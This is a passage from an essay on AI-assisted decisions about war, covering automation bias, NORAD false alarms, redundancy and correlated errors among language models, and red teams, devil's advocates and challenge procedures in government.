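5. Working with such systems can accustom people to acting, and so strengthen action bias, an irrational preference for doing something over doing nothing.

Renic concludes that AI will erode what he calls a tragic sensibility, the recognition that foresight is limited, uncertainty is permanent and unconstrained ambition is dangerous.

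His points about the meaning of success are the most convincing. He cites Libya in 2011, where NATO's military victory was never in doubt but political disintegration followed. Suppose software had given a 90% chance of defeating the regime's forces, and the chance of a stable government afterwards was 30%. The chance of achieving both would have been 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%. A brief that gave a "90% chance of success" would have been badly misleading about the war, because that figure was correct only for the fighting.

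The claim that software will make leaders less wise has weaker support. Renic cites Vietnam, where US officials relied on irrelevant and often inaccurate statistics and neglected the country's history and culture. That case shows that numbers can displace judgement, but it happened without AI. Renic also calls the human record of predicting victory dismal. His examples of action bias are goalkeepers, who tend to dive when they could stay still, and Lavender, which he admits is an imperfect parallel. His warning is plausible, but he offers no measurement of how software affects leaders' deliberations.

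### Could software make leaders more careful?

Leaders and commanders without AI also take shortcuts. In interviews, NATO commanders have described relying on professional judgement and intuition, and US Army planning guidance lets a commander who is very short of time develop a single course of action. Software that compared several courses of action would at least show that alternatives exist. It could also draw diagrams of a complicated situation, or use data from a smart watch to warn advisers when they are exhausted. President Bush's advisers, for example, were visibly short of sleep when they met the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

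Renic's objection applies to some of these uses much more than to others. A fatigue alert doesn't forecast the course of the war, so it can hardly create false confidence in victory. A ranking of military options depends on estimates of how each would turn out, so it has the problems he describes. If it contains only strikes, it also leaves out the option of waiting.

Holmes and Wheeler offer a more direct reply. They hope AI could help leaders recognise an adversary's fear. As Renic summarises it, they want to combine machine analysis with human emotional intelligence and creativity. In the border case, officials could ask the software how the neighbour's leaders might interpret their reinforcements. A good answer would make the officials less certain that the neighbour intends to attack.

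This use would support a tragic sensibility, but officials can trust a reassuring interpretation too much, just as they can an alarming one. A neighbour planning an invasion would want to appear frightened. The software's account of the adversary's fears is most useful as a hypothesis, with a note of what evidence would count against it.

### Do explanations reduce over-trust?

An explanation can make people trust a system more without helping them notice its mistakes. Suppose officials accept 60% of a system's correct recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones. If adding explanations raises those figures to 80% and 60%, the officials accept more advice of both kinds but are no better at telling good from bad. Useful explanations would lead them to accept more of the correct recommendations and fewer of the wrong ones.

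*Black Box Warfare* found that explanations reduced algorithm aversion and, according to the abstract that Schneier reproduces, promoted more thoughtful evaluation. Less aversion helps when the recommendation is sound, but it doesn't show that explanations would keep people from accepting a wrong recommendation presented with confidence, which is the greater concern in a decision about war.

In a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti found that explanations that are too simple, or that take too much mental effort, can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs got users to think critically about an output and verify it independently. Zerilli and colleagues discuss "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system to make users pay attention, for instance by having them record their own judgement before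 they see the machine's. They warn that users may like a system less the more it demands of them.

In the train example, the explanation "warning based on heavy rail traffic near the frontier" is clear and true, and it would persuade anyone who hadn't heard about the harvest. A link to the images would be more useful, because an analyst could see for herself that the trains don't stop near the tanks.

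### Does AI literacy training reduce it?

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that says states should train personnel to understand these systems and so reduce the risk of automation bias.

The evidence that teaching people about AI reduces overreliance is mostly indirect. West Point cadets, who receive instruction in AI, made fewer errors than the public, but Kahn and colleagues did not test the instruction itself. The cadets also differed in other ways: they had chosen a military career, were better at identifying aircraft, and took part three years after the comparison group, when AI was much more familiar. Horowitz and Kahn's results are also correlational. If their curve relating AI knowledge to reliance reflects cause and effect, a short introductory course could increase reliance by moving officials from the bottom of the knowledge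 scale to the middle.

Zerilli and colleagues are more pessimistic, writing that automation bias affects experts as much as novices, often despite rigorous training. This may be consistent with the West Point result, since the cadets still followed some wrong advice and their task was simple. To find out what training achieves, a ministry would have to train a random selection of officers, then give both trained and untrained officers a mix of sound and faulty recommendations.

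Specific warnings about a tool's limits may help more than general lessons. Zerilli and colleagues report emerging evidence from simulated trials that telling judges about the low accuracy of a criminal risk assessment tool can counteract some automation bias. Holding officials accountable for their decisions also seems to make them more discerning. In the border case, a note beside the model's warning could state that nobody has tested the model on rail traffic during a harvest. The note would give an analyst something to check before passing the warning on, which a course on how neural networks learn would not.

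## Do redundant sensors, models and advisers catch errors?

Redundancy gives a decision process more than one way to do the same job, such as a second sensor, model or adviser, so an analyst who doubts a warning has something to check it against. It catches an error only if the second source doesn't make the same one. Missile-warning centres have relied on redundancy since the Cold War, and their false alarms are the best record of how it works in practice.

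### False alarms from 1979 to 1995

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command, collects data from satellites and radars and sends warnings to other command posts. On 9 November 1979 its computers falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a test scenario had somehow entered the live system. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House memos, explained the episode to President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles approaching from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed none. Officers at two other command posts, which received sensor data directly, noticed anomalies within a minute. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote that it took less than six minutes to establish that the warning was false, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's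 *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though he was not aboard.

The alarms of 1980 had a different cause. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other posts to test the lines, in the format of a real warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 3 June the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers, showed 2 missiles, then 200 and later 2,020, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Bomber crews started their engines. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, an investigation by two US senators, found that three observations had exposed the error:

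- The sensors had detected no missiles.
- The numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack.
- Different command posts saw very different numbers.

The second and third observations would have helped much less in 1979, when a realistic scenario appeared at several posts at once. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false. A wrong assessment from a language model would probably resemble the 1979 alarm, since it would be coherent and everyone would receive the same text. To check it, people would therefore mainly need direct access to the original observations.

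People can also misread a launch that sensors detect correctly. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and the possible impact area of one included Alaska and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that officials ended their emergency call five minutes later, once they knew the missiles would land in Kamchatka. In January 1995 Russian radars detected a scientific rocket from Norway. Norway had notified the Russian foreign ministry, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Further tracking showed the rocket moving away from Russia. A second radar would have confirmed that a rocket was in the air, but the crews needed Norway's notice.

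The evidence on the Russian and Soviet cases is thinner. President Yeltsin said the day after the Norwegian launch that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and accounts of how serious the alarm became rely heavily on that remark. In the Soviet case, the duty officer Stanislav Petrov said he had doubted the missile warning of September 1983 partly because it showed only five missiles, when he expected an American first strike to involve many more. The details come largely from interviews he gave years later, and his job was to report the warning to others who would decide what to do. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) therefore goes further than the evidence supports when it credits him alone with preventing a Soviet nuclear launch.

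One of the best-known American false-alarm stories also rests on a single witness, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, retold Brzezinski's account in his memoirs. An aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and eventually reported 2,200 incoming missiles, then called off the alarm a minute before Brzezinski meant to phone the president. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour better because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

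All these cases also share a bias, because a false alarm that started a nuclear war would probably have left no archive to study. The perfect record of catching false alarms is therefore weak evidence about the chance of catching the next one. The record of survived false alarms is also incomplete. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD had kept no count of false messages from faulty equipment before June 1980, although its spokesmen thought there were two or three a year. Investigators also could not always establish a cause. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the 1979 fault and left open whether a person or a computer was to blame.

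### Two kinds of sensor

US missile warning relies on two kinds of sensor, which is called dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, while radars on the ground detect the missile itself. Things that fool one usually don't fool the other. In 1960, echoes from the moon triggered a warning of a missile attack at a radar in Greenland, but the moon doesn't look like a rocket motor to an infrared satellite. The Soviet false alarm in 1983 is usually attributed to sunlight reflecting off clouds, which can fool an infrared sensor but doesn't produce the radar track of a missile.

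Radar cannot immediately check a satellite warning of a missile attack. Satellites should detect a launch almost at once, but the radars that watch for intercontinental missiles should detect them several minutes later, in a flight of about 30 minutes. Until then, the radars would detect nothing even in a real attack, so the lack of a detection is not evidence of a false alarm. Missiles launched from a nearby submarine leave even less time for the check.

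Different sensors also give less protection if their data pass through the same computer. In November 1979 and June 1980, the sensor data were correct, and the error arose between the sensors and the people reading the displays. The satellites and one radar system sent their data to all four main command posts both directly and through NORAD, so officers could compare the direct data with what came through NORAD. Data from the other radars reached those posts only through NORAD. In the border case, the cabinet loses most of the benefit of having two kinds of sensor, a satellite and a listening post, if it sees their data only through one program's summary.

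### "Either" and "both" rules

A government with two warning systems has to decide whether to respond when either gives an alarm or only when both do. Responding to either one misses fewer attacks but produces more false alarms than requiring both.

Suppose the government adds a second system to the one that detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one hour per thousand. The second system is equally accurate, its errors are independent of the first's, and attacks still begin in one hour per million. In a billion hours there are 1,000 attacks, and both systems detect 0.99 × 0.99 of them, or about 980. They both give a false alarm in the same hour once per million hours (0.001 × 0.001), or about 1,000 times in a billion hours. So when both systems sound, the chance of an attack is 980 in 1,980, or about 50%, compared with 0.1% when there is only one system and it sounds.

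However, requiring both systems to raise an alarm increases the share of attacks missed from 1% to about 2%. The table also shows what happens if 10% of each system's false alarms have a cause that triggers both systems.

| Rule | Attacks missed | Time between false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 1% | 6 weeks | 0.1% |
| Either of two independent systems | 0.01% | 3 weeks | 0.05% |
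| Both of two independent systems | 2% | 114 years | 50% |
| Both, with 10% of false alarms shared | 2% | 14 months | 1% |

Neither rule suits every response. Before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. Hart and Goldwater report that afterwards, under most conditions, he had to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's first, which moved the command towards a "both" rule. A state could use "either" for reversible steps, such as moving people into shelters, and "both" for using force. Some preparations, such as dispersing aircraft, belong in between because a neighbour may take them as a sign of attack.

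An adversary can exploit both rules. If force requires two alarms, jamming one sensor may delay a response. If one alarm is enough, the adversary can trigger false alarms until nobody takes them seriously, a danger that Brown also saw in accidental alarms. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who handled the June errors so well could have recognised a real attack just after a burst of false data, but they had no answer.

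### One fault, two alarms

The last row of the table comes from the beta-factor model, which reliability engineers use for common-cause failures. The factor β is the share of a component's failures that also affect its backup. If *f* is the probability that one system gives a false alarm in a given hour, then:

probability of a double false alarm = β*f* + ((1 − β)*f*)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate faults that happen to coincide. With *f* = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this is

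0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 0.000101.

Shared causes therefore produce more than 100 times as many double false alarms as coincidence does. With both causes included, a billion hours contain about 101,000 double false alarms and 980 detected attacks, so the chance that a double alarm is real is about 1%. A cabinet that assumed independence would think it was 50%.

Adding a third system with the same weakness would leave the figure at about 1%, because the shared fault would trigger all three. Reducing β from 10% to 1% would raise the figure to about 8%. So a ministry might gain more from finding and removing shared faults than from buying another system. The 10% is an illustration, and a real warning process may produce too few serious false alarms for analysts to measure β reliably.

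Missed attacks can also have shared causes. If 10% of each system's misses were shared, two systems under the "either" rule would miss about one attack in 925, rather than the one in 10,000 expected if their misses were independent. An enemy trying to hide an attack would try to make both systems miss it.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Programs written by separate teams do not necessarily fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do. Students at two US universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, all from the same specification. The program had to examine simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

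Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and as many as eight failed on some. There were far more of these shared failures than independent failures could explain. Some cases were hard, and programmers who had never met made similar mistakes in them.

Critics questioned how well student programmers represent professionals. Redundancy still helped, since majority votes among three versions failed much less often than an average single program. But the experiment shows that separate authorship is weak evidence of independence, so multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs will underestimate how often they fail together.

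### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Companies train language models on overlapping collections of text, which is even more reason to expect shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

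Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only a little. With other features held constant, models from the same developer agreed on errors about seven percentage points more often on one set of questions and two points more often on the other. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A ministry that bought these two models as independent advisers could get almost the same errors from both.

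Some of the errors that models appear to share may be mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models can both answer correctly and be marked as making the same mistake. This would affect the most accurate models most, because they have few other errors.

The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is also not β. For example, if the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it repeats 30% of the first model's errors.

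A newer paper, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), found the same pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two of three Claude models gave the same wrong answers significantly more often than chance would explain, and they did so with high confidence. A second opinion is most needed to catch confident errors like these. The comparison is exploratory because it used only 46 science questions.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting. Models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of that gap may reflect weak models in the vote, and a ministry would not know in advance which model was best. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but if each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random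 would achieve 98.7%. If one model disagrees with the rest, that is a reason to recheck the evidence but not to believe that model.

A model used to check another can also miss errors that it would make itself. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, each grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. In the border case, both models may have been trained on the same articles about how armies move by rail before an invasion, in which case the second would approve the first one's reading of the grain trains.

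Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and estimated how many patterns each pair of models shared by measuring how much space a file-compression program saved when it compressed their answers together. They then measured shared errors on ten unrelated tests, using a scale on which zero is the agreement expected by chance, given how tempting each wrong answer was. The average fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. Choosing pairs whose answers differed in meaning had almost no effect on shared errors.

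This method could help a ministry compare suppliers that won't disclose their training data. But even the most different pairs of models shared more errors than chance would explain. The relationship is also a correlation across general tests, so two models that make different errors in mathematics may still misread the same troop movement.

### Can a backup make a process less safe?

Sagan, who studied close calls in the US nuclear arsenal, made the general case against redundancy in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He described three ways that adding guards at nuclear sites could reduce security.

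Adding a safeguard can create new dangers, just as an extra guard might help thieves. *The Limits of Safety* gives an example from missile warning. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its radar base in Greenland so that, if contact with the base was lost, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. In 1968 one of these bombers, carrying nuclear weapons, crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the base, the loss of contact could have been mistaken for an attack, the error the crew was there to prevent.

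People may also work less carefully because they expect someone else to notice a problem. Suppose an analyst catches 60% of false warnings, so 40% get through. The ministry adds an independent model that catches half of those she misses, so only 20% should get through. If she becomes less careful and catches only 20%, then 80% reach the model and 40% get through, the same share as before, although the ministry now believes it has two checks.

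Sagan also worries that people offset the added safety by taking more risk, as leaders would if they allowed less time for the decision because they had a second model.

Brown drew the opposite lesson from 1979. He told Carter that the redundant warning paths had made correct decisions possible and prevented any rash action. His account is first-hand and fits the other records, but he was reassuring a president about a system he was responsible for. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, stated that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. These claims are compatible because an international crisis falls far short of nuclear war.

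According to the National Security Archive, Sagan responded to such optimism by arguing that the false alarms could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. His point is strong because the Soviet exercise of March 1980 took place only eleven weeks before the chip failed. If both had happened on the same night, the sensors would have shown real missiles while the displays showed hundreds of false ones, and the best of the three clues would have been much weaker.

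The June alarm also shows how a safety procedure can add to the danger. Hart and Goldwater report that every command post already thought the data were false when a duty officer called a higher-level conference to end the incident. This step automatically started other preparations, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. A Soviet observer might have seen a command aircraft take off without knowing why.

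None of this proves that a single warning system would have been safer. Without the direct sensor data, officers in 1979 would have had only a convincing display of an attack. Sagan's argument is best read as a warning against assuming that a backup helps, and the three problems he describes suggest what to check before adding one. Redundancy also doesn't remove the original faults. The GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony from 1985, noted that false events had continued even with redundant systems in place.

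### When two agencies' systems disagree

Erskine and Miller report that several companies now offer their models to US defence and intelligence agencies, so different parts of a government may soon use different models. Suppose the intelligence service's system puts the probability of an attack at 85% and the foreign ministry's puts it at 30%. The disagreement usefully shows that at least one of them is badly wrong, but the cabinet still has to decide what to believe.

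Averaging the 85% and 30% estimates gives 57.5%, which the evidence may not support. It is better to find out why they differ. A probability of 85% means odds of about 5.7 to 1, and 30% means odds of about 0.43 to 1, so the odds differ by a factor of about 13. Differences in evidence, assumptions or both must account for that factor. If the foreign ministry's system has a report about the collapsed bridge and the other doesn't, and they otherwise agree, the cabinet should use the 30% estimate. If both have the same reports but start from different base rates, people have to judge which base rate fits. If neither agency can explain its figure, the cabinet should rely on neither.

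Leaders may instead choose the system that supports what they already want. Agencies can encourage this by asking their systems different questions or presenting only the answers that suit the agency. One protection is to agree in peacetime on a rule that any large disagreement between the systems must be reported to the cabinet, along with its cause. Someone outside both agencies would have to trace the cause, since each agency has an interest in the outcome.

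In human agencies, a second opinion can be right and still not change the decision. In 2002 experts at the US Department of Energy doubted that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for nuclear centrifuges, and the State Department's intelligence office agreed with them. The main US assessment recorded their dissent but adopted the majority view. Redundant advisers had caught the error, but no procedure required the majority to answer them. Organised dissent is one attempt to provide such a procedure.

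### What real diversity requires

Diverse data have to come from different observations, preferably of different things. Three satellite images of the same trains mostly repeat each other, while harvest statistics or a phone call to a grain merchant could contradict them. The sources also need separate routes to decision-makers. NORAD staff could not see what they were sending to other posts until NORAD installed a screen that showed them, after June 1980.

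A different method may be a more useful check than a second language model. A simple program that counts the trains that stop near the tanks can't write an assessment, but its count can't be influenced by theories about invasions from the internet. If it counts none, an analyst can check that result against the images.

Products from different vendors can still share a base model, training data or a cloud service, so a ministry would need to check for all three and test how often the products fail on the same cases. Diversity can also mean accepting a less capable backup. When the faulty component sent false information to the command posts again on 6 June, despite a correction meant to catch it, NORAD switched to a computer with completely different hardware and software. According to the Department of Defense, this computer lacked some of the displays that helped officers assess an attack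 in detail.

Advisers need different knowledge and the chance to form a view before they see the software's. In the border case, an economist who knows the harvest may be more useful than another analyst of tank movements. Advisers also need some independence from those who would carry out the response. Hart and Goldwater recommended that one command determine whether the country is under attack and another respond, although they admitted that nobody had studied the question much. Similarly, the analyst who thinks the trains carry grain should not report to the planners who have prepared the strike.

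## Do red teams and devil's advocates improve decisions?

Governments can also assign people to argue against an assessment or plan before officials adopt it. These challenge procedures have a mixed record. They seem to help most when the challengers know something that the majority doesn't, and when the leader has to reply.

### Four ways to organise dissent

- *Red team*: a group that did not write the assessment receives it together with its sources. Members list the assumptions it depends on, look for evidence against each one, and play the adversary to see how the plan might fail. They report to the person who will decide. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) recommends such techniques for countering biases in decisions at every level of an organisation.
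- *Devil's advocate*: the chair of a meeting asks one person to argue against the view that is winning, whatever she privately believes. The others answer her before they decide.
- *Rival analysis*: two teams receive the same raw intelligence and write separate assessments without seeing each other's. They then defend them in front of the decision maker.
- *Written case against*: before a recommendation goes to the cabinet, someone must write the strongest case for rejecting it. Its authors attach a reply, and the cabinet receives all three documents.

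In the border case, a red team might ask whether the trains stop near the tanks, and a devil's advocate might argue that the trains carry grain. A rival team would study the images without seeing the software's warning. The written case has less research behind it than devil's advocacy, but an aide can't remove it without someone noticing that a document is missing.

### Heng's challenge function

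Yee-Kuang Heng, a professor of public policy at the University of Tokyo, wants governments to set up such procedures well before a crisis. In a brief in Erskine's edited collection, he recommends that Australia's net assessment staff, who compare the country's military position with that of other states, take on a "challenge function" for intelligence produced with AI. He thinks teaching analysts about AI is necessary but not enough. Analysts who know that the software can be wrong still need permission to object and someone who will listen.

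Heng draws on the work of Micah Zenko, who has studied red teams, to discuss where such a team should sit. Leaders will overlook a team in an obscure part of the bureaucracy, while a team too close to the people it criticises may come to think as they do. In the border case, the red team could work in the cabinet secretariat, with full access to the intelligence service's material, and no one in that service would decide the team members' promotions.

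Heng also stresses that leaders must support the team. A red team has no authority of its own, so its influence depends on whether the leader reads and acts on its reports. If a prime minister visibly ignores one report, capable officials will conclude that the team is a bad place to work.

Heng adds that agencies should keep an audit trail of who handled an AI output at each stage, and that departments and allies should challenge one another. Britain's defence ministry already does some of this. It created an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge in 2022, and Defence Intelligence, another part of the ministry, supplies information to rebut the office's reports. Heng supports his proposal with examples like this one but does not measure whether such offices make assessments more accurate, and some older cases give reason for caution.

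### Team B

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let outside experts review the intelligence on Soviet forces that the agency's analysts were using. The best known of three panels, usually called Team B, was led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes and examined Soviet strategic aims. It concluded that the CIA had badly underestimated the threat, and the agency's own estimate became more alarming.

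Heng treats the Team B exercise as an example of useful competition. The procedure worked in that outsiders saw the raw material, wrote a clear dissent and influenced the official view. But the panel's forecasts were poor. It thought the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when the real number was about 235. It found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. By that reasoning, no lack of evidence could count against the threat. A CIA review in 1989 found that the agency's own estimates since 1974 had overstated how fast Soviet strategic forces would modernise, so on that question Team B had pushed them in the wrong direction. Pipes maintained that he had been right about Soviet doctrine, which is harder to check than a count of bombers.

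Much of the fault lay in the choice of panel members. A US Senate committee complained in 1978 that the panel reflected only one segment of opinion. If everyone knows beforehand that a rival team will find a larger threat, its conclusion is weak evidence that the threat is larger.

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment had more success challenging the CIA on Soviet military spending. It argued for years that the CIA underestimated military spending as a share of the Soviet economy, and in 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate. New information about Soviet prices was a large part of the reason, so the office's persistence doesn't fully explain the change.

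### Iraq and the duty to challenge

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nearly all the intelligence on the country's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from one source, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023), published by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, cites a presidential commission's finding on this source and adds that evidence of his fabrications never reached US policymakers.

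A Pentagon policy office under Douglas Feith produced its own assessment of links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, which was more alarming than the CIA's and reached leaders easily. Feith defended this as healthy criticism of the agency. Senator Carl Levin accused the office of manipulating intelligence to support the policy the administration already preferred. In 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general judged the office's work inappropriate, though not illegal. A government can therefore use a challenge procedure to get the answer it wants. One protection is to require a challenge to every recommendation for force, not only to assessments that leaders find inconvenient.

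Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016 and criticised Tony Blair for sidelining his cabinet and relying on a small group of advisers (Foster, 2016, *Iraq inquiry chair Sir John Chilcot calls on senior civil servants*). Chilcot told members of parliament that formal cabinet government brings "a duty to challenge" that "simply isn't there" in informal meetings on a sofa (Foster, 2016).

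The UK Ministry of Defence turned the inquiry's lessons into a handbook for officials, *The Good Operation* (2018). Its checklist of ten questions begins with why Britain should care and later covers whether outsiders have challenged the assumptions. Two of the handbook's instructions would be particularly useful in the border case. Officials should start by assuming that a problem has no military dimension, so that anyone who wants to use force has to argue for it. They should also include "do nothing" among the options and assess its benefits and drawbacks as they would for any other option.

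The handbook says officials have a duty to offer and invite challenge. Whoever rejects a challenge should explain why, with evidence when necessary, and must not sideline the person who made it. The dissenters on the aluminium tubes lacked similar safeguards. But the handbook also advises challengers to choose their moment, and often to use a quiet conversation or a gently worded email rather than a large meeting. This protects junior staff and working relationships, but it also means the cabinet may never learn that anyone objected.

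Roberts writes in *Virtuous Decision-Making in War*, a RUSI article, that the guide "merely scratches the surface" of Britain's poor record. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about British public services, cites the guide as an important example but warns that changing an organisation's culture is extremely difficult.

### Israel before October 2023

Israel created a permanent devil's advocate after its intelligence service misread Egypt's preparations for war in 1973. Officers in this small review department argue against the prevailing assessment. Its nickname, *Ipcha Mistabra*, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of research in Israeli military intelligence, wrote in 2007 that the department employed experienced officers and that its papers went to all the major decision makers. It therefore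 had much of what Heng recommends.

Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 still surprised Israel. According to Israeli press reports, the department's head had written papers in the preceding weeks questioning the belief that Hamas was deterred. The papers apparently did not predict the attack. The New York Times reported in late 2023 that an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit had come closer. In July she warned that a Hamas exercise matched an attack plan Israel had obtained more than a year earlier, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

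So Israel had both an official sceptic and someone who sincerely disagreed and had evidence, but neither changed the assessment. One explanation is that an office which always disagrees becomes easy to ignore. Hindsight also makes the case look clearer than it is, because after a disaster investigators find the warnings that were right but seldom count the earlier ones that were wrong. Without that count, nobody can judge how much weight the department's papers deserved in September 2023.

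### Assigned and sincere dissent in experiments

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that decisions made with a devil's advocate were better on average than those based on a single expert recommendation. Results were inconclusive for dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two plans built on opposing assumptions. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found that, in a planning task with 25 groups, devil's advocate groups produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry groups but took longer.

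The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether it matters that a devil's advocate is only playing a part. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant considered a compensation case and exchanged arguments with others, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of the others agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. A third either agreed too, sincerely favoured a high sum, or argued for a high sum because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical words. Participants who faced the devil's advocate tended to think of more reasons for the view they already held, whereas those who faced the sincere dissenter tended to consider more sides of the case.

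In a second experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*) counted good solutions instead of thoughts. Sincere dissent again led to more good solutions than a devil's advocate did, even when the advocate actually held the assigned view. Nemeth argues in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that this is because people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that even a dissenter who is wrong makes it easier for others to speak.

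These findings are more compatible than they seem, because Schwenk compared devil's advocacy with having no organised challenge, while Nemeth compared it with real disagreement. A chair who knows that an official has doubts should therefore call on that official, and appoint an advocate only if nobody disagrees. Neither line of research tested cabinets deciding on war, and a group that produces more good solutions to a laboratory problem may not be better at judging a neighbouring state's intentions.

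### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Some procedures are designed to make analysts question their own conclusions. In analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed, an analyst writes the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. She marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The table makes it easy to see that heavy rail traffic, for example, is consistent with both an invasion and a harvest, so it does little to show which explanation is right.

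Intelligence agencies taught Analysis of Competing Hypotheses for years before anyone tested it thoroughly on analysts. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) trained some intelligence analysts in the method and compared them with untrained colleagues on a task where the correct probabilities were known. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate. In a related 2019 test, Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel found mixed evidence that the method reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

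Counting inconsistencies could be part of the problem. Suppose three items are each twice as likely in an invasion as in a harvest, and one item is 20 times as likely in a harvest. In the method's simplest form, the harvest has three items against it and the invasion only one, so the analyst favours invasion. If the items are independent and both explanations were equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

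20 / (2 × 2 × 2) = 2.5,

so the harvest is two and a half times as likely. Mandel and colleagues got much better results from arithmetic. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaged those of several analysts, which cut the average error by 61%.

### Software that criticises a draft

In 2023, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) began a programme called REASON to build software that criticises analysts' drafts. According to IARPA's *REASON*, the software should work like a grammar checker for evidence and reasoning. While an analyst writes, it would point out evidence she has missed, including evidence against her conclusion, and help her judge which explanation has the strongest support. IARPA planned to fund the work for nearly four years and have an independent team test the software, but acknowledged at the start that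 there was "no guarantee of success". Its public descriptions give the programme's aims but no results.

The Curveball case was one of the failures that motivated the programme. Software could have helped only if it had access to the doubts about him. It can find a report that an analyst overlooked, but not doubts that another agency kept in a separate system or that an officer never wrote down.

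### Language models as devil's advocates

If a language model plays devil's advocate, nobody has to risk their career by dissenting. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested a language model in this role in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. Participants first predicted alone whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, then saw an AI's prediction and discussed as a group whether to follow it. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier offences out of the AI's training data. The AI was right on 66% of all test cases but on only 48% of those involving such defendants.

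A second model, GPT-3.5, then argued against either the AI's prediction or the group's majority. In some groups it only asked questions at the start, and in others it also replied to people during the discussion. When it argued against the prediction and replied to people, groups became significantly better at following good predictions and rejecting bad ones. Arguing against the majority had no significant effect. These results suggest that a critic should question the AI's recommendation rather than the group's opinion.

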